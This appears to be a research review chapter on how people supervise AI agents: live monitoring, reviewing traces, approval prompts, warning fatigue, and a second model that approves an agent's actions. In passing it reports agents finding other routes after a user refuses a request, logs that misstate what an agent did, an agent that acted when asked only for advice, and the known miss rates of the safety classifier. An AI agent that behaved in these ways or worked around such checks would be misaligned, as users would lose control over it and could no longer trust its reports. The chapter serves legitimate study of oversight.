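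*Supervision* means checking an agent's work, during or after the task, to find and correct errors. While the agent is working, the user can also intervene. If the agent only looks up prices for passes, checking afterwards is nearly as good as watching, but if it also buys the passes, a later check comes too late to prevent a wrong purchase.

### How developers supervise agents

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced software developers in July and August 2025. They found four forms of oversight: setting limits before the agent starts, planning the task with it, monitoring it live, and reviewing its work afterwards. The developers talked most about reviewing and rarely monitored an agent live. When they did, they mostly skimmed its reasoning or noticed indirect signs of trouble, such as an unusually long run.

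Dhanorkar and colleagues suspect that the developers watched so little because they had split their work into small tasks, which agents finished quickly. Intervening also did not always work. One developer found that an agent did not get back on track after a correction, and had to stop it, rewrite the instructions and start again. When tasks are short and corrections may fail, it can make sense to let the agent finish and then judge the result.

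The developers reviewed the results more closely when more was at stake. One approved every line of code that would become part of a larger system, while another happily let the agent "run wild" on prototypes. Reviewing was hard because they had not written the code themselves, and after each correction they felt they had to review everything again in case the agent had changed something else.

These habits may not suit other users. Twelve of the 17 developers worked for the same company as the researchers, and all 17 used agents for programming. Programmers can often test the result before anyone depends on it, but a student who has an agent email her professor can't test how the professor will react before the email is sent.

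### Watching an agent on deceptive websites

Watching should be most useful when a website is designed to mislead the agent. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, built websites with 16 kinds of *dark pattern*, a design that steers users into choices they might not otherwise make. On one site, for example, a box consenting to share the user's data was already ticked. In the first part of the study, AI agents used these sites alone. OpenAI's Operator, which controls a web browser, did best. It avoided 11 of the dark patterns by itself and stopped to ask the user in the other five cases.

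In the second part, 22 people each did eight tasks by themselves and supervised Operator on the other eight. They watched recordings of its work and could pause the video, let it continue or skip the rest if they disagreed with what it was doing. Averaging the published rates for each design gives the following picture:

| What Operator had done by itself | Number of designs | Avoided by people working alone | Avoided by people supervising Operator |
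|---|---|---|---|
| Avoided the deception | 11 | 90% | 98% |
| Stopped to ask the user | 5 | 33% | 54% |

Tang and colleagues write that supervision helped in 14 of the 16 tasks, but their table shows an improvement in ten, no change in four and a decline in two. It is also unclear how much the supervisors contributed. In the first row, Operator had avoided the deceptions without help, so a supervisor who just let the video run would have done well. The second row is better evidence that the combination helped, because someone had to make a decision there. Even so, supervisors fell for nearly half of these deceptions. Only about 11 people faced each design in each condition, so one or two people could account for some of the differences.

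Supervisors often avoided a deception without recognising it. Many stopped the task when the agent did something unexpected, such as accepting terms and conditions without scrolling through them. The same caution would also lead them to stop some harmless tasks.

Participants also noticed less of what was on the page when they worked with the agent. They reported seeing no deceptive design in 66% of cases, compared with 59% when they worked alone. Tang and colleagues attribute this to "attentional tunneling", in which people follow the agent's path and overlook everything else. One participant said, "The AI agent clicked one for me; I did not even see other ones." Thirteen of the 22 participants had to guess why the agent had made its choices, and eight described switching between its written plan and the browser, often missing actions as they did.

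A user can watch every click and still be a poor judge of whether the agent chose well. A student watching an agent buy a €250 flight can confirm that the date and destination are right, but she will not learn that there was a €180 flight further down the page unless she looks for herself.

### Supervising while doing something else

The participants in that study had nothing to do but watch. In everyday use, people are likely to hand over a task so they can do something else. *Sidekick* (Chang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested a display for this situation. Sidekick keeps a small window in view with a thumbnail of the agent's screen and a one-sentence summary of its progress. A second AI model compares screenshots from before and after each action, and the window changes from green to yellow, orange and red as failed actions accumulate. When the user returns to the agent, Sidekick replays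 the agent's actions with spoken commentary.

Thirty people solved arithmetic problems while an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.5 copied students' scores into a spreadsheet. The researchers had the agent introduce two errors into each column of 16 scores. Each correct score earned three points and each wrong one lost 12, so participants had good reason to check. Every participant used three displays, for two eight-minute sessions each:

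| Display | Errors left in the spreadsheet | Spreadsheet score | Seconds spent per visit to the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat messages only | 2.51 | 78.9 | 12.8 |
| Chat and a text summary that stayed in view | 2.32 | 68.9 | 10.5 |
| Sidekick | 1.31 | 98.4 | 8.6 |

Significantly fewer errors remained with Sidekick than with either alternative, and participants' arithmetic was no worse. Replacing a wrong score with the right one added 15 points, so the 1.2 fewer errors account for about 18 of the 19.5 points that Sidekick gained over chat alone. Time per visit did not differ significantly, but people at least did not need longer to check.

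Trust and confidence were similar with all three displays, although participants found Sidekick more helpful and felt better able to notice errors in time. Similar trust is reasonable if participants were rating the agent alone, since it made the same planted errors with every display. However, the question was about trust in the system, and a system with an unreliable agent is more dependable if it has a good alarm, so on that reading trust should have risen a little with Sidekick.

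The experiment does not show which part of Sidekick helped. Twenty-one participants praised the colours, but the window turned yellow only after more than three failed actions in a row, so it may have stayed green after a single wrong score. The replay may have been more useful for finding such errors. Green is also a form of silence in Meyer's sense, and users may rely on it too much. With the text summary, the colour never changed, and one participant said this "made it seem everything was fine".

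The results also depend on the size of the penalty for an error. In pilot sessions, participants overlooked errors when the penalty was smaller and avoided using the agent when the penalty was larger. The 12-point penalty therefore produced an unusual situation in which people both delegated to the agent and checked its work. Someone who lets an agent tidy her holiday photos probably has much less reason to look at the colour of a window.

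### When people step in

An agent could make supervision easier by asking for help only when its user would want to step in. Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues studied when that is in *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026). They recorded 20 people using CowPilot, an agent that works in the user's browser. Each person did ten set tasks, such as finding a return flight within a budget, and ten of their own. Participants could pause the agent at any point, take some steps themselves and hand control back.

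People stepped in for three main reasons:

- The agent had made a mistake or was repeating the same action.
- It was doing something the user didn't want, often because the instructions had left out a preference. Someone who asks for toothpaste may think about the brand only when the agent picks the wrong one.
- The website was too difficult for the agent, or the user took over early to prevent a mistake.

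Only the first reason clearly implies that the agent performed badly, which supports the earlier point that intervention rates are a poor measure of distrust.

Guo and colleagues also divided the participants into four groups. "Hands-off" users almost never stepped in, and "hands-on" users did so often. "Collaborative" users made short corrections, typically earlier in the task, and then handed control back, while "takeover" users stepped in late and tended to finish the task themselves. These groups are a useful description, but they may not be stable types, because the study had only 20 participants and the researchers had set their clustering method to find four groups.

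Next, they trained AI models to predict at each step whether the user would intervene. The reported improvement of 61.4–63.4% is the rise in accuracy, in percentage points, over the same models before training. The best trained model was right 85.3% of the time. Always predicting no intervention would have been equally accurate, because users intervened at only about one step in seven, although the trained model did identify some interventions. Its score for good timing was 0.303 out of 1, compared with 0.293 for Claude 4 Sonnet without special training.

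Guo and colleagues gave the agent a prediction model so that it asked for help only when the user seemed likely to intervene. Sixteen people used this version, and their ratings averaged 36.8% higher than earlier ratings of the original CowPilot. The six questions covered topics such as the user's sense of control, whether stepping in was worth the effort, and whether the agent saved time. None were about trust, and the comparison did not measure whether users caught more errors.

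The predictions were only moderately good, so the ratings may have risen because the agent interrupted people less often, regardless of timing. Testing a version that asked equally often but at random moments would help show whether timing mattered. The comparison is also weak because only four of the original 20 participants returned, and the other 12 raters had never used the older version. The researchers combined the two groups because their ratings did not differ significantly, but a test with four people in one group would detect only large differences.

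Even a model that perfectly predicted when users step in would have a drawback as a safeguard, because it learns from what users did, including the errors they overlooked. If most users fail to notice that an agent has picked a "non-refundable" fare, the model learns to let the agent continue. Participants in *Babysitting AI Agents* rated the most severe failures as the hardest to notice, so the training data would be least reliable for those failures.

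### Finding errors after the run

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues ran three studies of how people check agents' work, each with 12 employees of a large technology firm. In the first, participants ran three tasks at once and supervised them as they liked. Ten of the 12 completed attempts at a question about an aquarium produced a wrong answer. In six of those, the agent could not find the price for a child and estimated it. Only three participants noticed, and none of them got the correct answer. Others noticed a problem and let it pass, including one who said "I'm just gonna trust it" despite seeing that the agent was not using the aquarium's official website.

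When another participant ordered a pizza and side dishes, the agent's log listed three items in the shopping cart. The participant believed the log, although the browser showed only two. An action trace can thus contain both evidence of what happened and the agent's own account of it. Here, the screenshot was the evidence and the text beside it was the account. Some of the developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed similarly took an agent's plan as a faithful record of what it had done.

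In the second study, the researchers made three kinds of summary by hand and asked people to judge finished runs by an agent based on GPT-4o. All participants could still open the full trace.

| Summary | What it showed | Wrong answers caught | Average time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | The main steps in order | 9 of 23 | 391 seconds |
| Citation | A short justification with links to screenshots | 12 of 23 | 390 seconds |
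| Specification | A checklist of requirements, and the assumptions the agent had made | 15 of 23 | 525 seconds |

People caught the fewest errors with the flowchart, which showed the most about the overall process. When they accepted a wrong answer, they often explained that the agent's approach seemed reasonable. An agent can visit the right websites in a sensible order and still read the wrong line of a price list, and a flowchart of its steps would not show the mistake. But each summary came with different tasks, so the flowchart may have had the hardest ones. People also spent longer with the specification, and the extra time alone could explain some of the errors they caught with it.

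The third study was a fairer test. Twelve new participants each judged eight answers from an agent based on GPT-5, four with Magentic-UI's original display and four with a new one. The new display kept the full trace but added a checklist of requirements, a list of assumptions, and links from each item to the relevant text and screenshots. Half of the answers were wrong. The published averages imply these results:

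| | Original display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers that people caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Right answers that people accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Average time to catch an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence after accepting a right answer (1–7) | 5.0 | 4.7 |
| Confidence after accepting a wrong answer (1–7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

Overall accuracy rose from 73% to 77% with the new display, but only because nobody using it rejected a right answer. The display did not help people catch more errors. They caught errors about 40 seconds faster on average, though with so few cases this could be chance.

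The change in confidence is more worrying. With the original display, people were noticeably less confident in the wrong answers they accepted than in the right ones, and that doubt could have led them to look again before acting. With the new display, they were about as confident in wrong answers as in right ones. The increase for wrong answers is barely distinguishable from zero and is based on 11 missed errors with each display, so a larger study might find a much smaller effect.

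A likely cause is the green tick beside each requirement that the agent claimed to have met. The researchers filled in the checklist by hand from the agent's own account, so a requirement got a tick even if the agent was wrong about it. The ticks looked like the results of an independent check but only repeated the agent's claims. A second AI model might fill in the checklist more accurately, but Advani's tests of AI judges showed that a confident report can mislead such a model too.

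### Seeing more steps and trusting correctly

Seeing more of an agent's work may not help people trust it more accurately, though designers often assume it will. In research on AI advice, explanations can make people follow recommendations more often without making the joint decisions more accurate. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues cite a large body of work in which explanations often failed to improve people's decisions or their reliance on AI. They also cite a 2024 review of 106 experiments by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, in which people working with AI did worse on average than whichever of the two was better alone.

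The participants who accepted wrong answers because the agent's process looked reasonable seem to have made the same mistake of treating a plausible account as evidence that the answer was right. Some accepted an answer because it came with supporting screenshots, without looking at every screenshot.

Unlike many explanations of advice, a trace includes records of what happened. If a student's agent books a flight for the wrong day, a screenshot of the booking page shows the date, whatever the agent says. Whether this helps depends on how easily she can find that screenshot among the others. Vasconcelos and colleagues argued in 2023 that people weigh the effort of checking an AI's answer against the benefit, and that explanations can reduce overreliance when they make checking easier. The links in the new Magentic-UI display may have reduced that effort, but people still missed 11 of the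 24 errors. Participants often checked the parts that were easy to verify, such as the arithmetic, and missed an error elsewhere.

None of the experiments varied only the number of steps that people saw. Both displays in the third Magentic-UI study included the full trace, and Sidekick also added an alarm and a replay. The closest evidence comes from the second study, in which participants ranked the designs. On average, they liked the full Magentic-UI trace least, but those asked about checking thought it would help them most. The study did not test how many errors they caught with the full trace alone, so it is unclear whether they were right.

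The studies also measured different things:

| Study | Trust | Errors caught or avoided | Confidence | Opinion of the system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, third study | – | Same number caught | Higher, especially after missed errors | Easier to navigate, but still overwhelming |
| Tang and colleagues | – | More deceptions avoided, fewer noticed | – | Convenient, but with less control |
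| Chang and colleagues | Similar | Fewer errors left | Similar | More helpful |
| Guo and colleagues | – | – | – | Higher ratings |

A dash means the study did not report that outcome. Where a study reported more than one outcome, they often did not change together. In the Magentic-UI study, confidence rose without better error detection, and in the Sidekick study, error detection improved without more trust or confidence. A developer who tests a new display only by asking users how confident they feel could therefore choose one that makes users worse at knowing when they are wrong. Similarly, high ratings for an agent that interrupts less are weak evidence that its users are safer.

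Calibrated trust is harder to measure than any of these, because researchers would need to vary the agent's performance. They could show some people the work of an agent that is right 95% of the time and others the work of one that is right 70% of the time, with either a short or a detailed trace. If detail helps, people's willingness to delegate the next task should differ more between the two agents when the trace is detailed. *Plan-Then-Execute* found that involving users in an agent's work did not reliably calibrate their trust, so it is far from certain that detail would help.

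### Better agents and longer use

Most of these experiments used models from 2024 and 2025, and the participants had little time to get used to them. Each Magentic-UI study and each session on deceptive websites took an hour, and the Sidekick experiment lasted little longer, excluding breaks. None of the experiments followed the same users through weeks of ordinary work, so they provide little evidence about how people behave once an agent is familiar.

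Experience with an agent could help people supervise it. One developer told Dhanorkar and colleagues that knowing what an agent gets wrong, and what it gets right almost every time, helped them decide how to guide it. In Lee and See's terms, trust that varies by task in this way has higher functional specificity. Several participants in the first Magentic-UI study also expected to learn over time where they needed to check. But experience with an agent that rarely fails could also make people complacent.

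There is some evidence about trust outside the laboratory. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Unintended Consequences in Human-GUI Agent Collaboration for Web Browsing*, analysed 221 Reddit posts and interviewed 14 users of agents that operate websites and apps. The problems ranged from misunderstood instructions to wrong purchases and privacy violations. Users described losing trust and then supervising the agent more closely, limiting what they asked it to do, or running it on a separate system. However, the researchers chose the posts because they described something going wrong. The posts show that failures can reduce trust, but not how often this happens or whether users later regained it.

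More capable agents would also change the economics of checking. In the third Magentic-UI study, half of the answers were wrong. With the original display, people took an average of 233 seconds per answer, caught 54% of the errors and rejected 8% of the right answers. If they performed equally well on other sets of 100 answers, the results would be:

| Wrong answers in 100 | Errors caught | Right answers rejected | Checking time per error caught |
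|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 27 | 4 | 14 minutes |
| 10 | 5 | 8 | 72 minutes |
| 2 | 1 | 8 | 6 hours |

These figures are rough, since the rejected answers are based on only two participants' judgements. They probably also overstate how many rare errors users would catch, because complacent users would miss more of them. Still, six hours of checking may be worthwhile if the one error would have made a company lose its customer records. For aquarium tickets, it would be better to accept the occasional mistake, or to check only the answers that depend on an assumption.

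## Whether asking for approval restores the position of an advised person

Unlike a review after the run, an approval prompt lets the user stop an action before it takes effect. The students in the study by Pochampally and colleagues, for instance, wanted their assistant to ask before it sent an email. With such a prompt, the user seems to be back in the position of someone who receives advice. The argument runs as follows:

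1. An agent that asks before it acts presents a recommendation.
2. The user can judge that recommendation.
3. The user does judge it.
4. Findings about advice therefore apply to the agent as well.

The premises hold for some prompts. A student who sees the finished email and the professor's address before deciding whether to send it is in much the same position as one who reads a recommendation, but many prompts are less like advice.

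### Requests and recommendations

An approval prompt often covers only one step, whereas a recommendation usually covers a whole decision. To write the email, an assistant might ask to open the notes folder, run a script that searches the project files, save a draft and connect to the mail account. The student could approve all four requests without seeing any of the message.

Refusing an action is also harder than rejecting advice. She can reject the recommended internship and still have three offers to choose from. But if she refuses to let the search script run, the assistant stops halfway, and she has to tell it what to do instead or finish the job herself. At step 14 of 20, she would first have to find out what it did in the previous 13. She may therefore approve a step she has doubts about.

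Refusing a request may not stop the agent. According to *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners handle permission requests, agents are designed to look for another route after a refusal. One interviewee refused several requests, saw the agent continue with a different approach, and could not tell whether it was staying within the limit they had tried to set.

### Whether the user can judge the request

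Approval prompts from programming agents often show a single command. An example in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) is "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but runs whatever code the script contains. User review played a part in 105 of the 290 incident reports the study examined. In 80 reports the user had let the agent act without prompts, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative. Because the reports cover only cases that went wrong, they don't show how often an uninformative prompt leads to harm.

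Most approval prompts in current products show one raw command. More informative prompts exist, but according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), they mostly accompany whole plans and file edits, where the user can compare the old and new versions.

Even experts can misjudge a request they understand. Aviation researchers call approval before an action *management by consent* and a veto *management by exception*. In *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, Olson and Sarter (2001) had 30 Boeing 757 pilots fly eight descents while responding to instructions from air traffic control. Each descent contained a conflict, in which either the instruction had incompatible goals or the automation was going to carry it out inappropriately.

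The pilots often missed the conflict and let the automation proceed, especially under time pressure. They were particularly bad at noticing problems with how the automation would carry out an instruction, most of all when it did more than they expected. Olson and Sarter blame poor feedback from the automation and the difficulty of predicting what it will do next.

The experiment covered only management by consent, so it does not show which arrangement is safer. It does suggest that the advantage of consent is smaller than it looks. A pilot who agrees to a wrong action because he hasn't noticed the conflict gets the same result as one who fails to object to it.

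### Approving plans and steps

In *Plan-Then-Execute*, He, Demartini and Gadiraju tested both kinds of approval with an agent based on GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model. Their 248 participants completed six simulated tasks: exchanging currency, paying a credit card bill, booking a television repair, setting alarms, booking flights and planning a trip to Japan. The agent first wrote a plan, then turned each main step into an action.

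About half of the participants could edit the plan before work began, while the rest had to accept it. Independently of this, about half could approve, correct or replace each action, while for the rest the agent acted automatically. All participants said whether they trusted the plan, and later the execution, to produce a correct outcome. The researchers counted trust in a plan as calibrated if a participant trusted a plan with the top quality rating or distrusted one rated lower.

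| | No involvement | Approved actions | Edited plan | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated trust in the plan | 51% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Calibrated trust in the execution | 66% | 65% | 64% | 65% |
| Tasks completed correctly | 54% | 53% | 47% | 56% |

None of these overall differences was statistically significant. (The second row leaves out tasks where participants had made the plan worse.)

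Half of the agent's plans were flawed, so someone who trusted every plan would score 50% in the first row. Among participants who could not edit the plans, about 87% trusted them, whether the plans were flawed or correct. The researchers suggest that the flawed plans were convincing because they were clearly organised and covered most of what the task required.

However, the measure makes people look more gullible than they were. The currency plan was flawed because one step contained two transactions, and the agent could turn each step into only one action. The tutorial explained this rule, but few people would think to look for such a mistake. The credit card plan also counted as flawed, but it led to the right result 78% of the time without any help, so trusting it was reasonable.

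The plan for Japan was correct, but the agent usually chose an itinerary that did not match the request, and only about 5% of trips came out right when it acted automatically. Letting people check each action raised this to about 22%, so most trips were still wrong. This was the only task on which checking significantly increased correct results. Participants weren't simply approving every action, since 114 of the 124 who could correct actions did so at least once during the experiment.

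Editing the plan raised success on the currency task from zero to about 12%. But it lowered success on the alarm task from 92% to 78%, because some people spoiled a correct plan. People who took part in planning or execution were less confident in that stage, and doing both was more mentally demanding. General trust in the assistant did not change significantly.

These results only partly support the argument's second premise. People can correct some errors when an agent asks for their approval, but a plausible plan is hard to judge. Newer models probably make fewer formal mistakes, and the remaining ones may be harder to see.

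### What a high approval rate shows

Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). An earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, puts the figure at 93%.

Such rates are compatible with careful review. Suppose that 20 of every 1,000 requests are unsound. One user examines each request and makes few mistakes, while another refuses 3% at random:

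| | Unsound requests refused | Sound requests refused | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful user | 18 of 20 | 12 of 980 | 97% |
| Careless user | 1 of 20 | 29 of 980 | 97% |

Anthropic suggests that users scrutinise plans more than prompts, because they reject 39% of plans but refuse 3% of prompts. That may well be true, but a plan also contains more to disagree with, and someone who rejects one may only want a small change.

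Changes in users' behaviour over time are also ambiguous. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and people with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. A turn is the work the agent does between the user's request and the point where it stops. Anthropic concludes that experienced users replace step-by-step approval with active monitoring, but The Decoder, a technology news site, says that they "don't intervene much more often".

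The data end in early 2026 and cover people who signed up after mid-September 2025, so anyone with 750 sessions must have averaged about five a day. Such people may have been keener to delegate from the start. The rise in interruptions is also weak evidence of closer attention. A user who sees every request can stop a bad action by refusing it, but one who has switched off the prompts can only interrupt, so interruptions would increase even if nobody became more watchful. Only 32% of interruptions were meant to correct the agent or give it missing technical context, while 17% happened because it was slow, stuck or doing too much.

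Switching to automatic approval does not necessarily mean that people trust the agent more. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that people may approve repeatedly out of habit, fatigue or a need to get on with the task. In a small survey for *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 13 of 16 people used "Always Allow" just to get rid of prompts, and only three read prompts carefully.

### Planting a dangerous request

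Researchers can distinguish careful from careless approval if they know which requests are bad. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a programming study and, once per session, replaced the text of an approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers did not know that the study was about approvals, and nothing dangerous ran if they approved the command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

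This is strong evidence against the premise that users judge what they approve. It also suggests that fatigue within a session is the smaller part of the problem, since about 83% of testers approved the command even early on. Some may not have understood it, and others may have brought the habit of clicking "yes" from their daily work. Part of the fall from 17% to 5% might also come from people who click quickly reaching 50 prompts sooner.

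Anthropic published the result to support a change that removes most prompts, and the testers had less to lose than most users because they were not working on their own projects. People would probably catch more dangerous commands when their own files were at risk, but even if they caught three times as many, they would still miss nearly 60%.

### Getting used to warnings

Security researchers have studied the longer-term effect as *habituation*, a weaker response after repeated exposure. *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) followed 102 students for three weeks. Every weekday, the students chose, installed and ranked three phone apps from an online store. Before each installation, a warning listed what the app would be allowed to do. The researchers had told the students to reject any app that could charge their credit card, delete their photos, record them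 at any time or sell their browsing data.

At first, students rejected 87% of these risky apps. After three weeks, those who always saw the same warning design rejected 55%, while those whose warnings kept changing colour, layout or animation rejected 76%. The students had seen an average of fewer than five warnings a day, whereas a programmer may get dozens or hundreds of requests from an agent. A day or more without warnings partly restored their caution.

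Some of the decline may have come from learning rather than inattention. The apps were safe, so students who ignored a warning suffered no harm and had some reason to take the next one less seriously. The same thing happens to someone who approves hundreds of sound requests. But refusing was easy in this experiment, since the store offered ten apps a day and the students needed only three. Refusing an agent's request interrupts the work, which gives people another reason to agree.

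Changing how an approval prompt looks can keep people's attention, but someone who sees "python3 setup.py" in a flashing box still can't tell from the prompt what the command will do.

### Which findings about advice apply again

An approval prompt can put a person back in the position of someone being advised if it lets her decide on the result she cares about, not just on one step towards it. A prompt to check an email before it is sent often does this, but a request to run a search script usually doesn't. When a prompt covers only a step, findings about advice should be applied with much more caution.

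The findings about overreliance on advice seem to apply best to requests for approval. Participants who trusted flawed plans behaved like people who follow a wrong but convincing recommendation. But the rates measured in advice experiments probably don't apply. Participants in the flood experiment got feedback on every forecast, while a programmer may see hundreds of requests, nearly all of them sound, and never learn whether the few she refused would have done harm.

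Asking for approval also loses most of the accuracy gained by combining two judgements, as delegation does, because the user can only say yes or no. Editing a plan or a draft gives her more influence, although the alarm task shows that she can use it to make the result worse.

### Asking about fewer actions

An agent could instead ask for approval only when an action is risky or hard to reverse. Anthropic estimates that 0.8% of the actions agents took through its programming interface were irreversible. The estimate is rough because Claude classified the actions, but if it is close, an agent could ask about every irreversible action without asking often.

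Showing users fewer prompts makes them safer only if they catch a larger share of the dangerous requests they see. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, of which ten are dangerous. If users see all of them and catch 13.6% of the dangerous ones, as the testers did, they stop about 1.4. Now suppose the agent asks about only 200 actions, including eight of the ten dangerous ones. If users catch 17%, the testers' rate early in a session, they again stop about 1.4. They benefit from answering 9,800 fewer prompts, but they are no safer. To stop four, they would have to catch half of the dangerous requests they see. This could happen, because 4% of the prompts would now be dangerous instead of 0.1%, and people would have more reason to read them.

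*Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from simulations with assumed levels of fatigue. Fewer prompts help only if the remaining ones are those that matter. In the same simulations, an attack that split a payment into small pieces always got past fixed rules that didn't limit the total, and never got past rules that did.

Users also decide which actions an agent can take without asking, and they often allow too much. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had created a rule that let some commands run without asking for approval. Many of these rules covered everything run through a programming language such as Python, which Anthropic considers essentially the same as allowing any command. The prototype in *Options, Not Clicks* instead limits each "Always Allow" to a specific boundary. This reduces what a careless click can permit, which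 may be more realistic than expecting people to take more care.

### Approving a whole plan

A user can also approve a plan once and let the agent carry it out. This resembles advice more closely, because she judges a whole approach when refusing it is easy. The 39% rejection rate suggests that people use this chance to refuse.

But the agent still makes choices that the plan did not cover, as in the earlier case of the two deadlines. In *Plan-Then-Execute*, about a third of the tasks with a top-rated plan ended in a wrong result. In roughly half of these failures, the agent chose the right type of action but got a detail wrong, such as a date or an amount. Plan approval therefore works better alongside a prompt before any irreversible step than in place of one.

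### Letting a second model decide

A second AI model can also review the agent's requests in place of the user. In August 2026 Anthropic made this the default for new Claude Code sessions on several of its subscription plans. Routine actions, such as reading files, go ahead without review. For other actions, the second model receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations, so the agent cannot use them to argue for approval. A quick check flags anything suspicious, and a slower one decides whether to block it. When an action is blocked, the agent looks for a safer way to continue, and the user has to step in if blocks accumulate.

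The reviewing model blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the experiment with testers. In an earlier test, it missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone further than its user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could easily be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The model also blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions. At the 17% and 0.4% rates, it would stop about eight of the ten dangerous actions in the example above and block about 40 harmless ones.

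Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of these, 6.3% of sessions with manual approval involved serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of sessions with the reviewing model. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users chose their own settings and flagged sessions are unusual. Anthropic concedes that the change is arguably a step backwards for someone who reads every request carefully, and does not consider the model a replacement for careful human review when the stakes are high.

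People may also dislike letting the AI decide whether to ask. All 16 participants in *Options, Not Clicks* sided with the researchers' prototype, which leaves that choice to the user, when its result differed from that of a system that lets the AI choose. But the sample was small, and the participants knew they were evaluating the prototype.

A reviewing model may make an agent safer, but it does not turn the user back into an advised person. She no longer sees most proposals, and she has to trust a second system. She relies on that system in Meyer's sense, taking the absence of an objection as a sign that nothing is wrong. But the model checks only for actions that are dangerous or that the user did not authorise, so it can miss other errors. It might stop an assistant from deleting a student's project files, but it would probably not block a polite email that asks her professor the wrong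 question.

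## Trusting an agent to stay within what was authorised

A student who gets an internship recommendation from an AI assistant asks whether the recommendation is good. If the assistant sends an email, she can also ask whether it should have sent the email at all, even if it is well written.

An assistant that only advises seldom raises the question of whether it stayed within what was authorised, except about the information it gathers. If it reads a user's private messages to find out which city she would like to work in, it may have gone too far before it recommends anything. An assistant can also start acting when it was asked only for advice. Mittal and colleagues report that a Reddit user complained about an agent that started rewriting a piece of work when the user wanted only recommendations.

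### Ability, benevolence and integrity

Mayer, Davis and Schoorman's account of trust between people helps to separate doing a task well from respecting its limits. In it, *ability* is competence at the task, *benevolence* is goodwill towards the person who trusts, and *integrity* is keeping to principles that this person accepts. Pochampally and colleagues apply the scheme to agents, treating output quality as a matter of ability and respect for what the user has authorised as a matter of integrity.

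For the email, ability means that the text is accurate and tactful. Benevolence means that the assistant serves the student's interests rather than, say, those of the company that sells it, and integrity means that it sends only what she has allowed it to send. These terms are useful even if software has no motives, because they can describe how its developers built it and how it behaves.

An agent can act with benevolence but without integrity. If an assistant adds a request for a deadline extension because an extension would help its user, it serves her interests but exceeds her instructions.

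### Five tasks for twenty students

The internship comparison and the email to a professor were two of five tasks that Pochampally and colleagues gave to 20 computer science undergraduates at Virginia Tech. All 20 had used ChatGPT, but none had used OpenClaw or a similar agent. They worked with invented documents and a test email account. After each task, they answered seven questions on scales from 1 to 5 and described its most confusing or risky aspect. The table gives three of the average ratings, with the tasks in the order everyone did them:

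| Task | Success | Trust | Wish for the agent to ask before acting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a tuition deadline in a folder | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send the email | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare internships and recommend one | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check which file to submit for a course | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

Students trusted the agent most when it recommended an internship and least when it sent the email. Their trust was significantly lower for the email than for every other task except the schedule. Students' wish to approve the action beforehand differed between the internship and email tasks even more than their trust did, by 2.15 points, and was significantly higher for the email than for any other task.

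Pochampally and colleagues conclude that people adjust their trust to the task instead of trusting or distrusting an agent overall. They also suggest that stakes matter less than whether an action is irreversible and visible to others, because the submission check had the highest stakes but received ratings much like those of the low-stakes tasks. But in that task the agent only identified the right file and left the student to submit it, so it was giving advice. The email was the only task that asked the agent to do something outside the student's computer, so the study can't show whether students reacted to the irreversibility, to the professor as audience, or to an agent that acted. The researchers acknowledge that the tasks differed in several ways at once.

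Students also rated the email a full point less successful than the recommendation. Some of the lost trust may reflect doubts about the agent's ability, unless students marked the email down because the agent sent it unseen. A recommendation leaves little to approve, so the question about prior approval fits it poorly, which may explain part of the rise from 2.50 to 4.65.

Each rating comes from a single question that the researchers wrote for the study, so one ambiguous wording can distort a result. All the participants came from one university, and they did the tasks in a fixed order, so novelty may have affected the early ones. This version of OpenClaw sent emails without showing them first, so students may have been judging that design more than agents in general.

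### Delegation regret

All 20 students commented that the agent had sent the email without asking, and 18 wanted a preview. Most still thought the text was adequate or good. Pochampally and colleagues call this *delegation regret*, in which the user accepts that the agent did the work competently but regrets that it acted without her approval. It differs from automation surprise because the user understands what happened.

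"Regret" may be too strong for some of these comments. The students were answering a question about the most confusing or risky aspect of the task, so even a satisfied student might have named a concern. One student wrote that sending the email unchecked might be risky, but that the agent "did a good job with the information provided".

More puzzlingly, the students had asked for the email to be sent, so their request, read literally, authorised exactly what the agent did. One acknowledged making the request ("Even though I prompted OpenClaw to send the email once written") but still thought the agent should have waited for a person to review the email.

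The puzzle mostly disappears once we notice that the email had not been written when the student typed her request. She could authorise the agent to send a suitable email, but not this particular one. The student quoted above gave a similar reason, saying they might have wanted to add or remove some of the context.

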